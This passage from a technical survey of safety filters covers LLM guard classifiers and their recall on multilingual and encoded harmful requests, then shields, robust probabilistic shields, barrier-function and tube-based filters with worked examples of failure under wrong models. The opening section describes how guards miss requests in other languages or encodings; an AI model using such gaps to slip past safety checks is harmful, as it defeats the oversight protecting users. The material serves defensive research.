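Checking responses as well as requests helps less if the guard has the same weakness on both. On the PolyGuard benchmark, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 57 percent on responses, about the same as on requests. But on RTP-LX, its recall was 64 percent on responses and 29 percent on requests. Gaps between languages also remain when guards check responses. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that WildGuard, an open guard, had an F1 of 75 percent on English responses and 44 percent on Arabic ones. Qwen3Guard-4B, a multilingual guard, scored 79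 percent in both languages.

### Reading the guarded model's own representations

Since the guarded model may understand a request that a separate guard does not, Verma and colleagues built a classifier that uses the model's own internal representations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers looked for the one where a sentence and its translation are most alike. They calculated for each layer

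U = average similarity of translations − average similarity of unrelated sentences.

In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, U was highest at layer 57 of 81. The researchers averaged that layer's output over all tokens and trained a small network on the averages, using 2,800 English examples and their translations. They did not change the guarded model.

The classifier was right on 86 percent of test items in 53 natural languages and on 73 percent in 20 artificial encodings. In languages absent from its training it scored 82 percent, compared with 75 percent for a PolyGuard model that the researchers had retrained on the same languages. It is also fast because it uses representations that the guarded model computes anyway. On one benchmark it took 0.04 seconds, while the fastest separate guard took 4.85 seconds.

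These accuracies reflect misses more than false alarms, because several of the benchmarks contain only harmful prompts. Average accuracy was 73 percent on four benchmarks that also contain harmless text. When Wang and colleagues tested the classifier in *Omni-UBench*, it had the highest average recall of all 15 models on disguised requests and accepted 96 percent of ordinary harmless inputs. But it also flagged 77 percent of the inputs without any content, so some of its high recall may come from flagging inputs that look unusual.

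A filter of this kind shares its encoder with the planner. In the earlier car example, a shared sensor meant that the filter and the planner could make the same mistake. Sharing has an advantage here, because a model that cannot understand a request is also less able to help with it. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a closed model through an online service must use a separate guard.

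## Shields computed from a model of the environment

Engineers write down a shield's environment model, and an algorithm computes from it which actions to permit. Engineers can therefore trace exactly what happens when the model is wrong, whereas a content classifier's assumptions about the world are hard to list.

### From a rule to a list of permitted actions

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from two inputs. The first is a safety rule written in temporal logic, which can express timing and order, as in "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". A standard algorithm translates the rule into an automaton, a finite set of states with transitions between them. The automaton enters an error state as soon as something breaks the rule.

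The other input is the environment model, which is also an automaton. It specifies which observations can follow which actions, but not their probabilities, and it can leave out everything irrelevant to the rule. It enters its own error state if it receives an observation that the model excludes.

The algorithm combines the two automata into a game, in which each state pairs a state of the rule with a state of the model. In every turn, the environment picks an observation and the system picks an action. The system loses if the game reaches the rule's error state while the environment is still following the model. A system that can win against the most hostile environment the model allows is also safe in milder ones, and real environments are rarely hostile.

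The next step is to find the winning region, the set of game states from which the system can always avoid losing. The usual method works backwards. It first removes the losing states. Then it removes every state in which the environment can pick an observation that makes all of the system's actions lead to removed states, and it repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states are the safe set of this finite model. The shield permits exactly the actions that lead to one of these states.

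Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to. Each blocked action could lead to a violation, whatever the system did afterwards, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far. Blocking less would require a more precise model.

A shield's guarantee assumes that the model covers the true behaviour, meaning that every sequence of actions and observations that can really happen is possible in the model. Including sequences that never happen causes only false alarms, but leaving out a real one can cause a miss. If the model leaves one out, the proof still shows that the rule's error state can occur only once the model's error state has occurred, "and hence the abstraction turned out to be incorrect". The proof gives no minimum time between the two, and they can occur in the same step.

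### A water tank with too much inflow

The paper's main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and not at all while it is closed. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second at all times. The tank must never run dry or fill up completely, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The planner's task is to save heating energy. The relation between energy use and water level is unknown, but the shield can be computed without it.

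The resulting game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. Its thresholds are easy to check by hand. Opening the valve commits the system to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres if nothing flows out. From 93 litres the level can rise to at most 99, but from 94 it can reach 100, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve commits the system to three seconds without inflow, during which 3 litres can drain, so the shield keeps the valve open until the tank contains at least 4 litres.

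Suppose the pressure in the supply pipe rises and the true inflow is 3 litres per second. The planner opens the valve at 93 litres, as the shield permits, and nothing flows out. The level is 96 litres after one second and 99 after two. The tank overflows in the third second because it would need to hold 102 litres.

The model allowed at most 95 litres after the first second, so a shield that reads the level every second receives evidence of the model's error two seconds before the three-second rule allows the valve to close. But the construction does not use this evidence. A shield only has to work in environments that fit its model, so the game counts any departure from the model as a win for the system. Alshiekh and colleagues call the result a "paradise state". Every action is then a winning one, so the shield blocks nothing from then on. In the tank, the planner could still prevent the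 overflow by breaking the three-second rule and closing the valve early, but the shield would not make it do so.

If the engineers had allowed for 3 litres per second, the shield would have prevented the valve from opening above 90 litres, and the tank would have been safe with slightly less usable capacity. Allowing for the error in the model is not enough in other cases, such as a valve that leaks when it is closed. If the model includes the leak, the winning region is empty, because the environment can keep the outflow at zero until the tank fills up. The engineers would then have to assume some minimum outflow or install a drain.

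Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in several simulations. A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall as it learned to drive around a block, while a car without one was still crashing at the end of training. In their grid-world experiments, the model described the environment exactly. Such tests confirm that the method works with a correct model, but they don't measure how often engineers get the model right.

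### Why a point estimate is unsafe

Shields that permit only risk-free actions are too strict for environments where every action carries some small risk. Probabilistic shields instead permit an action if the probability of harm is below a limit. Their environment model is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Engineers rarely know these probabilities and have to estimate them from data.

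The simplest estimate is the observed frequency. Suppose a robot crosses a wet patch of floor 1,000 times without falling. The estimated probability of a fall is zero, so a shield that relies on this estimate lets the robot cross as often as it likes. But if the true probability were q, the robot would still complete all 1,000 crossings with probability (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰. A standard 95 percent confidence interval, the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, extends up to the q at which this probability is 2.5 percent:

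q = 1 − 0.025^(1/1000) ≈ 0.37 percent.

At that rate, the robot would have a 31 percent chance of falling at least once in its next 100 crossings. After 20,000 crossings without a fall, the upper end of the interval would be about 0.018 percent, which still allows a 1.8 percent chance of a fall in 100 crossings.

### Robust shields

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each point estimate with such an interval. They then imagine an adversary who chooses the true probabilities from anywhere inside the intervals. For each state s they compute a number β(s), an upper bound on the probability of breaking the rule if the planner acts as safely as it can and the adversary does its worst. In states where something has already broken the rule, β is 1. In all others it has to satisfy

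β(s) ≥ min over actions a, max over distributions P, of Σ P(s′) β(s′),

where P ranges over the distributions that the intervals for a allow and the sum is over the possible next states s′. The right-hand side is a worst-case version of the Bellman operator, the standard tool for computing the long-term value of a state from the values of its successors.

The shield also keeps a violation budget, which is the probability of a violation that it can still accept. The budget starts at p, the limit for the whole run. For each action, the shield assigns a new budget to every possible next state, which must be at least that state's β. The action is permissible if the average of the new budgets, under the adversary's worst choice, is no more than the current one. (The planner may also choose randomly between actions, in which case the condition applies to the mixture.)

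Suppose the budget is 5 percent and a robot can take a shortcut that leads either into a narrow corridor, where β is 40 percent, or onto open floor, where β is 1 percent. In the data, the robot ended up in the corridor 10 percent of the time. With this point estimate, the risk is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 4.9 percent, just within the budget. If the interval for the probability of entering the corridor runs from 5 to 15 percent, the worst-case risk is 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.85 × 0.01 = 6.85 percent, and the robust shield blocks the shortcut. It will allow the shortcut if further data bring the upper end of the interval down to 10.2 percent.

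The soundness theorem states that if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, any planner that obeys the shield breaks the rule with probability at most p. All the intervals have to be right at once, so each has to be wider than if it were the only one. With 1,000 transitions to estimate and 95 percent confidence overall, the upper end of the interval for the wet floor rises from 0.37 to about 1.05 percent. A violation can happen because misleading data produced a wrong interval, or by chance even when the intervals are right. If p is 5 percent and the confidence is 95 percent, the total probability of a violation can be almost 10 percent.

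Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions of each of three simulated environments. In one, a media player has to limit its use of fast downloads while keeping its buffer filled. In another, an agent crosses a grid with bombs, and one move in ten goes astray. The third is a Pacman game with a ghost that moves partly at random. The Pacman shield ignores the coins because they do not affect safety. Its model therefore needs only 4,624 states, even though the coins alone can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways.

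The researchers collected between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. The robust shields stayed within the required limit at every sample size where they could be computed. Shields based on point estimates often exceeded it with small and medium samples, even though their planners often earned high rewards. As the data grew, the rewards under the robust shields approached those under a shield that used the exact probabilities. With too few samples, there was sometimes no robust shield. In a version of Pacman where the player's own moves can slip, for example, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no behaviour met the limit in the worst case.

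Each measurement used only 15 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over three training runs. This is enough data to detect large violations but too little to confirm a 5 percent limit precisely. The method also needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. A simulator can easily provide these samples, but it is then another model that has to match reality.

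### Transitions that nobody has seen

The wet-floor calculation assumed that the engineers knew a fall was possible, but engineers often do not know which transitions can occur. A transition missing from the data may be impossible or just rare, so the interval for its probability always extends above zero. If the shield has to allow for all such transitions, the adversary can send the system from any state directly to failure with a small probability at each step. The worst-case probability of failure then approaches one as the run gets longer, so the shield cannot guarantee safety over a long run.

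Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a common workaround and assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability p_min. Data can then rule a transition out. If the lower ends of the intervals for all the next states observed so far add up to more than 1 − p_min, no other transition is possible, except for the small chance that the intervals are wrong.

If all n trials of an action have the same result, the lower end for that result is 0.025^(1/n). This exceeds 99 percent after 368 trials, which is enough if p_min is 1 percent. A p_min of one in 1,000 requires about 3,700 trials, and a p_min of one in a million requires about 3.7 million. These trials are needed for every action in every state.

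The same data cannot justify the choice of p_min. Suppose a floor tile gives way once in 10,000 crossings, and the engineers have assumed a p_min of one in 1,000. After 3,700 crossings the robot has probably not fallen, so the shield treats a fall as impossible. More confidence in the intervals would not help, because the assumed p_min is too high.

Engineers can instead list the possible transitions and estimate only their probabilities from data. This needs fewer samples, but it brings back the covering condition of the original shields, since someone has to vouch that the list is complete.

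### Learning the model while acting

The remaining option is to start with a poor model and improve it during use. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) starts with no model. Its algorithm builds an automaton from the actions and outcomes observed so far and periodically recomputes the shield. It merges states that have behaved alike, so after a crash in one place the shield can block a similar action elsewhere.

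The shield treats actions with unknown outcomes as safe, because blocking everything untried would stop the planner from learning, so the planner still makes many mistakes. On a small grid shared with a second robot, the average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, though in a car-racing game it fell by about 77 percent. The safety proof applies only once the learned automaton covers the real system, and the data may never be complete enough for that because the shield restricts what the planner tries.

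In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the possible transitions are known and learn only their probabilities. They compare cautious shields, which use the worst case in each probability interval, with optimistic and point-estimate versions. A cautious shield can treat an action that the planner has hardly tried like one that the data show to be risky, and so block the exploration that would show the action to be safe. The researchers therefore let the planner ignore the shield and act at random in 5 percent of steps, so the shield does not protect those steps during training.

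A cautious shield did not always produce a safer policy. In a simulation of aircraft collision avoidance, the planner found an imperfect route early and collected most of its data there. The route then looked safer than the alternatives, whose intervals were still wide, so the shield kept the planner on it. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3 percent of episodes, above the shield's nominal limit of 5 percent. When the researchers updated the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the figure rose to 12.9 percent.

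These shields also check only a fixed number of steps ahead, while those of Alshiekh and colleagues cover the whole future. In one environment, the planner chooses at a crossroads between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1 percent of episodes, and with 100 or more it was always safe. Better probability estimates would not have helped the shields with shorter horizons, because the harm lay beyond the last step they checked.

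The strength of a shield's guarantee depends on what its designers know about the environment at the start. *RECREG* (2026) presents one design with three modes. If the exact transition probabilities are known, the shield guarantees safety from the first step of training. If it has to estimate them, the guarantee is statistical. In the third mode, the shield learns the risk of each action without a model. The only guarantee is then that these risk estimates converge, so the shield offers little protection early in training.

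*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines a learned model with a fallback policy computed in advance. Designers have to verify only the fallback, which can be much simpler than the learned policy. But the fallback must be safe in an environment whose behaviour they do not yet fully know.

### When friction or gravity changes

More data improves a learned model only if the environment stays the same. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) studies robots for which friction, gravity, mass, damping and inertia change between episodes. The robot cannot measure these parameters, so its shield infers their effect from recent movements.

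Before the robot is in use, a neural network learns a small set of basis functions g₁ to gₖ from 1,000 recorded episodes. During use, the shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

b₁g₁(x, u) + … + bₖgₖ(x, u),

and computes the weights by fitting the sum to recent transitions. The weights then serve as a compact description of the current physics. When the robot comes near a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the planner, predicts the result of each and subtracts a margin for prediction error. It sets the margin from recent errors by conformal prediction, a statistical calibration method. If no action passes, it takes the one with the best score.

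Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ),

where δ is the probability that the prediction error exceeds the margin and ε is the share of steps in which no safe action is available. They aimed for a δ of 2 percent. If ε is 5 percent, the bound is 6.9 percent. Even if ε is zero, it allows 20 violations in 1,000 steps.

The proof assumes that the errors stay within the margin 98 percent of the time, which the calibration method aims for but cannot ensure in every new environment. The shield also runs without the margin for the first 100 steps of each episode, when it is still collecting data and has the least data about the new conditions. The analysis requires the parameters to stay constant within an episode, so it does not cover a robot that drives from carpet onto ice during one.

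The researchers trained two simulated robots on four tasks with parameters between 0.3 and 1.7 times their normal values. They then tested the robots with parameters at 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5 times normal, and added obstacles in three of the tasks. In these tests, the shield combined with a safety-oriented training method balanced reward and safety better than most alternatives.

The detailed training figures are more mixed. With 10 sampled actions per decision, the combination had a lower violation rate than the same learning algorithm alone in four of the eight pairings of robot and task, and a higher rate in the other four. With 50, it had a lower rate in seven. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if people rely on the guarantee outside its assumptions, particularly where the recorded episodes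 contain few extreme conditions.

Adaptation also works only if the recent movements contain the relevant information. A car that has been cruising at constant speed on a straight road has collected almost no data about how well its tires grip. Tapping the brakes could provide this data, but the planner or the shield would have to do so while there was still enough room to stop.

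## Disturbance bounds in barrier-function and tube-based filters

A shield's model lists the transitions that can occur. Such a list is impractical for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously, so barrier-function and tube-based filters use equations of motion and a disturbance bound, the largest deviation from those equations that the filter has to withstand. If the true disturbance exceeds this bound, designers can often calculate how far the system can stray outside the safe set.

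### The barrier condition

Suppose a robot is rolling towards a wall and has to keep a certain clearance. Let h be its remaining distance beyond that clearance, so that h is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. The filter enforces

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a constant that the designers choose. The condition lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Even if the planner always drives towards the wall as fast as the condition allows, h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

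If the robot's command u is its speed towards the wall, then ḣ = −u and the condition becomes u ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when h is 2 m, and at up to 0.5 m/s when h is 0.5 m.

For many other systems, the rate of change has the form ḣ = a(x) + b(x)·u, where a is the change in h without any control and b is the effect of the command. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) turned such conditions into constraints in a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation that a computer can solve many times per second, and applied the method to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. In a filter, the program finds the command closest to the planner's proposal u₀:

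minimise |u − u₀|² subject to a + b·u ≥ −αh.

With a single constraint and no limits on u, the filter leaves u₀ unchanged if it meets the condition and otherwise adds (s/|b|²)b, where s is the amount by which u₀ falls short. This is the smallest change that makes up the shortfall. When the planner proposes 3 m/s at h = 2 m, the shortfall is 1 m/s and the filter reduces the speed to 2 m/s. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) derive a solution of this kind and prove that the command varies without jumps as the state changes, as long as b is never zero.

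For a car, b is zero if h is only the distance to the wall, because braking changes the speed first and the distance later. Designers then have to include the speed in h, for example by subtracting the stopping distance.

### When the disturbance exceeds its bound

Now suppose the floor slopes and pushes the robot towards the wall at up to δ metres per second. To stay safe against every push within this bound, the filter has to enforce the stricter condition

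u ≤ αh − δ.

With α = 1 per second and δ = 0.2 m/s, the robot stops 0.2 m earlier than it would without the bound.

If the true push is δ + e, the filter still allows only for δ, so all that remains of the guarantee is

ḣ ≥ −αh − e.

To see how far h can fall, let k = h + e/α. Since e/α is constant, k changes at the same rate as h, and the inequality becomes k̇ ≥ −αk. This is the original barrier condition with k in place of h, so if k starts positive, it stays positive, and h stays above −e/α.

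An excess of 0.5 m/s with α = 1 per second therefore allows an intrusion of up to 0.5 m. If the robot starts at h = 2 m and the planner keeps driving towards the wall, h reaches zero after about 1.6 seconds and then slowly approaches −0.5 m. At h = −0.5 m, the filter would command a retreat at 0.7 m/s, which cancels the true push.

Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, develop a general theory of this effect. A safe set is input-to-state safe if the system stays in a somewhat larger set whose size depends on the disturbance. For the robot, the larger set is h ≥ −e/α. They were motivated by earlier work with barrier functions, in which small sensing errors had caused vehicles to cross the limits of narrow lanes and delays had caused collisions between flying robots. Engineers usually added a buffer, but they had no theory for choosing its size.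 *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the idea to humanoid robots.

The larger set is useful only if it contains nothing dangerous. Going 0.5 m past h = 0 is harmless if h = 0 is a line one metre from the wall, but it is a crash if h = 0 is where the robot touches the wall.

The disturbance's effect on h also has to stay limited. Kolathaya and Ames give an example in which a state x must not exceed 2 and zero input is safe without a disturbance. The effect of a disturbance grows with x², so a constant disturbance of 1 drives x from 2 towards infinity. If the controller applies −x² instead of zero, their theorem guarantees that x never exceeds 2.25 under the same disturbance.

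The formula holds only if the filter can also reverse an intrusion. In the slippery-road example, let h be the car's distance to the wall minus its stopping distance on a dry road. At 20 m/s and 25 m from the wall, h is zero. On a dry road, full braking would keep it there. On the slippery road, h falls at half the car's speed, so e is at most 10 m/s, and with α = 1 per second the formula gives an intrusion of at most 10 m. But the car needs 50 m to stop, so it would end up 25 m past the wall's position if nothing blocked it. The formula fails because the filter would have to make h rise again once it is negative, and brakes can at best stop it from falling.

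### Errors in the measured state

A filter rarely has the true value of h. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) handles this by requiring the barrier condition to hold for every state that could have produced the current measurement. If the robot's distance reading can be too high by up to ε, and ĥ is the value of h calculated from the reading, the condition becomes

u ≤ α(ĥ − ε).

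When ε is zero, this is the ordinary barrier condition. If the true error is ε + η, the robot can intrude by up to η. A larger α reduces the intrusion from an unexpected push but not this one, because the robot is heading for the wrong place. Where the effect of a command depends on the state, a measurement error also makes that effect uncertain, and the uncertainty grows with the size of the command.

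*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) still assumes a known bound ε on the error of the state estimate. Designers can obtain this bound from the known properties of the estimator or from verification tools.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) adds a general robustness term to the barrier condition and proves that the original set remains safe if the errors in the state are small enough. Larger settings for this term give stronger guarantees, but if they are too large, the command fluctuates drastically in response to tiny changes in the state.

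### Tubes around a planned path

Tube-based filters plan several steps ahead, whereas a barrier-function filter checks only the current rate of change. At each step, a tube-based filter looks for a plan that starts with the proposed action, keeps a margin from every failure state, and ends in a set where the system can remain. If there is no such plan, the filter uses the closest action for which there is one.

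The margin is the radius of the tube. A simple example is the system

x⁺ = 0.5x + u + w,

where x⁺ is the next state and w is a disturbance of at most 0.1 in either direction. The filter plans a path z without disturbances, z⁺ = 0.5z + v. If the system applies the planned actions, so that u = v, its deviation s = x − z follows

s⁺ = 0.5s + w.

A deviation of at most 0.2 becomes at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 at the next step. A system that starts on the planned path therefore always stays within 0.2 of it. If x must stay between −1 and 1, the plan must stay between −0.8 and 0.8.

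If the true disturbance can reach 0.2, the tube needs a radius of 0.4. The filter still plans with a radius of 0.2, so x can reach 1.2. This intrusion of 0.2 is twice the excess disturbance of 0.1 per step because half of each deviation carries over to the next step. For this system, the intrusion is the excess divided by 1 − 0.5, and this divisor plays the same role as α in the barrier formula. For a system that retains 90 percent of each deviation, the intrusion would be ten times the excess. The filter also replans at every step, and there may be no plan from a state outside the tube.

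A correction towards the planned path makes the tube narrower. Many predictive filters apply u = v + K(x − z), where the designers fix K in advance. With K = −0.3, only 20 percent of each deviation carries over, and the radius falls from 0.2 to 0.125. But the filter must reserve 0.0375 of the actuator's range for corrections. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) chooses the correction together with the plan instead of fixing it in advance.

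A tube can also cover measurement errors. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022) uses a single tube for both the disturbance and the error in the state estimate. According to *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023), predictive filters typically have larger safe sets than robust barrier functions, but their optimisation can take too much computation.

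### Choosing the bound

Engineers can derive a disturbance bound from motor and sensor specifications, the weather a system has to work in, or the differences between predicted and recorded movements. They can also set a margin statistically, which gives a probabilistic guarantee.

Hsu and colleagues note that for any recorded history, some set of disturbances makes the model fit the data. A single recorded deviation larger than the bound therefore proves that the bound is too small, but no recording can prove that it is large enough. For example, records from drones flown only in light winds provide no evidence of how large the disturbances would be in a storm.

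Choosing a generous bound can leave the filter with no action it can permit. In the tube example, a bound of 0.5 on w requires a radius of 1, which fills the permitted range and forces the plan to stay at exactly zero. With any larger bound, no plan is feasible.

The same can happen to a barrier-function filter with two constraints. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor and the designers allow for a sideways push of 1 m/s in either direction. With α = 1 per second, the filter requires the robot to move away from any wall for which h is below 1 m. If the two values of h add up to less than 2 m, no sideways speed satisfies both constraints. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, list such infeasible programs among the open problems of barrier-function filters, along with deadlock, where a system stays safe but stops making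 progress.

A system can also be overcautious when a solution exists. Hsu and colleagues describe early self-driving prototypes that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Designers sometimes deliberately accept a smaller safe set. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds an artificial disturbance when calculating the safe set so that the system returns to the set if something pushes it out. This makes the set smaller and the filter more restrictive.

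### Delays, missing variables and contact

An additive bound works best for a disturbance whose size does not depend on what the filter does, such as wind. Such a bound can also cover other model errors, but it often has to be too large to be useful.

Delay is hard to cover with an additive disturbance bound. Suppose a robot is waiting 0.4 m from the edge of its safe set, its distance readings are a quarter of a second old, and α is 5 per second. When the planner asks for full speed, the filter permits 5 × 0.4 = 2 m/s. The reading stays at 0.4 m for the next quarter of a second, during which the robot travels 0.5 m and ends up 0.1 m outside the set. With α = 1 per second, it would start at 0.4 m/s and never cross the edge. Raising α helps against a steady push but makes the overshoot from delay worse. An additive bound that covered the delay would have to allow for the largest possible difference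 between the current command and an earlier one, which can be the whole range of commands. If the delay is known, it is better to predict the state at the moment the command will take effect.

A missing variable can sometimes count as a disturbance. *Computation of safe disturbance sets using implicit RPI sets* (2023) divides a system into a part that the controller measures and a part that it does not. It restricts the measured part so that the unmeasured part stays within a known range, and treats the unmeasured part as a bounded disturbance. In a simulation, the controller satisfied all the constraints without the missing measurement, but was more cautious than one that had it. The method requires a correct model of how the two parts interact. It does not work if the unmeasured part grows by itself, as the cart's position did in the example of the balanced pole.

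Contact is difficult because forces change abruptly. A robot arm can move freely near a cereal box, but once it touches the box, a few centimetres of movement may tip the box over. A disturbance bound that covers the contact force would restrict the arm even far from the box. *Sim2CBF* (Knoedler, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a physics simulator as the environment model and treats the mass of the box, rather than the contact force, as uncertain. The filter simulates a fallback movement for the lightest and heaviest permitted boxes, 1.3 and 1.7 kg, and uses the worse result. It prevented toppling in 92 percent of 50 simulated trials. The failures do not contradict the paper's proof, which covers only a system without disturbances and only the instants that the filter simulates.

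Errors in the predicted effect of a command cause similar problems. If a drone carries an unknown load that makes it 30 percent heavier, each unit of thrust accelerates it about 23 percent less than the model predicts. The resulting error in acceleration is small when the drone hovers gently and large when it has to swerve, which is when the filter depends most on an accurate model.

### Tests with the wrong model

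*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated race car to test how much a wrong model matters. Neural networks learned the car's dynamics and the barrier function from data. The researchers labelled a training state as safe if at least one of 22 simulated emergency manoeuvres avoided the obstacle. All the data came from a track with a friction coefficient of 1.0.

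They then lowered the friction without retraining anything and drove the car at 4 m/s through 16 obstacle layouts. A run was unsafe if the car hit something or left the track.

| Friction | Unsafe, planner alone | Unsafe, with filter | Reached goal, planner alone | Reached goal, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| 0.70 | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

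The filter seems to have helped under both conditions, but 16 layouts are too few to be sure. Vamsi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for a friction of 0.70. The difference at 0.85 would have a p-value of 0.25 by the paired test they used for their main results.

The filter was not guaranteed to avoid obstacles in these tests, even at the original friction, because it can relax the barrier condition at a penalty so that its optimization problem always has a solution. It never exceeds the motor and steering limits. It relaxed the barrier condition in 0.16 percent of steps at the original friction and in 1.0 to 1.4 percent at lower friction.

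A filter with the wrong kind of model was much less safe than no filter. At the original friction, the researchers also tested a conventional barrier-function filter whose equations leave out tyre slip and motor lag. At 4 m/s, the car was unsafe on 70 of 200 layouts with this filter, compared with 12 with the planner alone and none with the learned filter. At 3.5 m/s, it was unsafe on 58 layouts with the conventional filter and one with the planner alone.

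The learned filter fails at 6 m/s, where the front tyres lose their grip and the calculated effect of steering on the barrier function for the wall changes sign. The filter then steers into the wall. No margin for the size of the disturbance corrects this, because the error is in the direction of steering.

The tests also show a drawback of a large α. On the 12 layouts where the planner alone was unsafe, raising α from 5 to 10 lowered the obstacle barrier's smallest value from 0.29 to 0.14, because the car could approach obstacles faster, though it still had no accidents.

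A learned barrier function can also become outdated even when the rest of the filter is correct. Knoedler and colleagues trained one for a simulated car that had to avoid two obstacles, and it was safe in all 100 trials. They then replaced the two obstacles with a single one in the middle and retrained the world model and the failure detector, but not the barrier function. The old barrier function was safe in only 11 percent of trials. Their own filter, which recalculates its barrier from the current model, was safe in 95 percent before the change and 94 percent after it.

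### Filters that estimate the disturbance

A filter can estimate the current disturbance from the difference between predicted and measured movement, rather than allow for the worst disturbance. It then needs a margin only for the estimation error. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control Under Uncertainty* (Chen, Gao and Lin, 2023) presents a method that estimates the disturbance together with the unmeasured parts of the state, and tests it in simulations of adaptive cruise control and a self-balancing scooter.

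These methods still need a bound on how fast the disturbance changes. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) assumes limits on both the uncertainty and its rate of change. In the simplest case, the estimator corrects its error at a rate λ and the disturbance changes by at most c per second, so the error settles at no more than c/λ. If a push changes by at most 0.2 m/s each second and λ is 10 per second, a margin of 0.02 m/s is enough once the estimator has settled. That margin covers a strong wind if it is steady, but the estimation error from a sudden gust can exceed it.

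*Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026) applies the filter to a reference model whose behaviour is known exactly. An adaptive controller makes the real system follow this model, and the safety margin shrinks as the tracking error falls. In a simulation of a drone with wrong parameters, an ordinary barrier-function filter let the drone hit an obstacle, while the new filter guided it around the obstacle.

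The theorem assumes that the unknown parameters are constant and that the designers know upper limits on the parameter errors and on how quickly the barrier function can change. Part of the margin depends on these fixed limits, so that part remains even when tracking is perfect. A drone that drops its load in flight violates the assumption of constant parameters.

*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for such sudden changes. The filter stores a large bank of candidate models, for example with different winds and loads. At each step, it scores the models by how well they predicted the last few movements. The barrier condition then has to hold for the best model and for every other model whose score is within a chosen tolerance of the best score. The filter relies on the best model alone if the tolerance is zero, and becomes a worst-case filter over the whole bank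 if the tolerance is very large.

The researchers tested it on a simulated drone that had to fly through five gates. The wind reversed suddenly three times, and an unknown load made the drone 30 percent heavier. They tested each filter from the same 26 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of models | 100% | 100% |
| Three other adaptive filters | 62–88% | 62–88% |
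| Worst-case bounds on wind and drag | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed model without wind or load | 46% | 0% |

The worst-case filter was safe only because the drone climbed out of the test area within 0.35 seconds and never returned. The three other adaptive filters represented the whole error as an additional force, so they could not identify the load's effect on the thrust. Before every collision with these filters, the program had no solution near an obstacle, and the software applied the planner's original command, which directed the drone straight toward the goal. A better fallback might therefore have prevented some of these collisions.

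The safety theorem for the bank of models has several conditions. The bank must always contain a model that does not overestimate safety, and the filter must retain that model. The program must have a solution at every step. When the environment changes, the change itself must not make the current state unsafe. AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that a large enough tolerance always retains the necessary model if the bank contains one, but the filter cannot calculate how large the tolerance must be, so only a tolerance that retains the whole bank is certain to be enough.

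They therefore chose the tolerance by experiment. In further simulated flights, raising it from zero to 0.05 increased the typical closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 cm. For the hardware tests they set it to zero, which needs the least computation but makes the filter most likely to discard the model the theorem requires. In eight flights past an obstacle, with a fan blowing the drone towards it, the drone stayed in the safe set every time, whereas with a fixed model it left the set in six of the eight.

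## Setting a filter's threshold from data when conditions change

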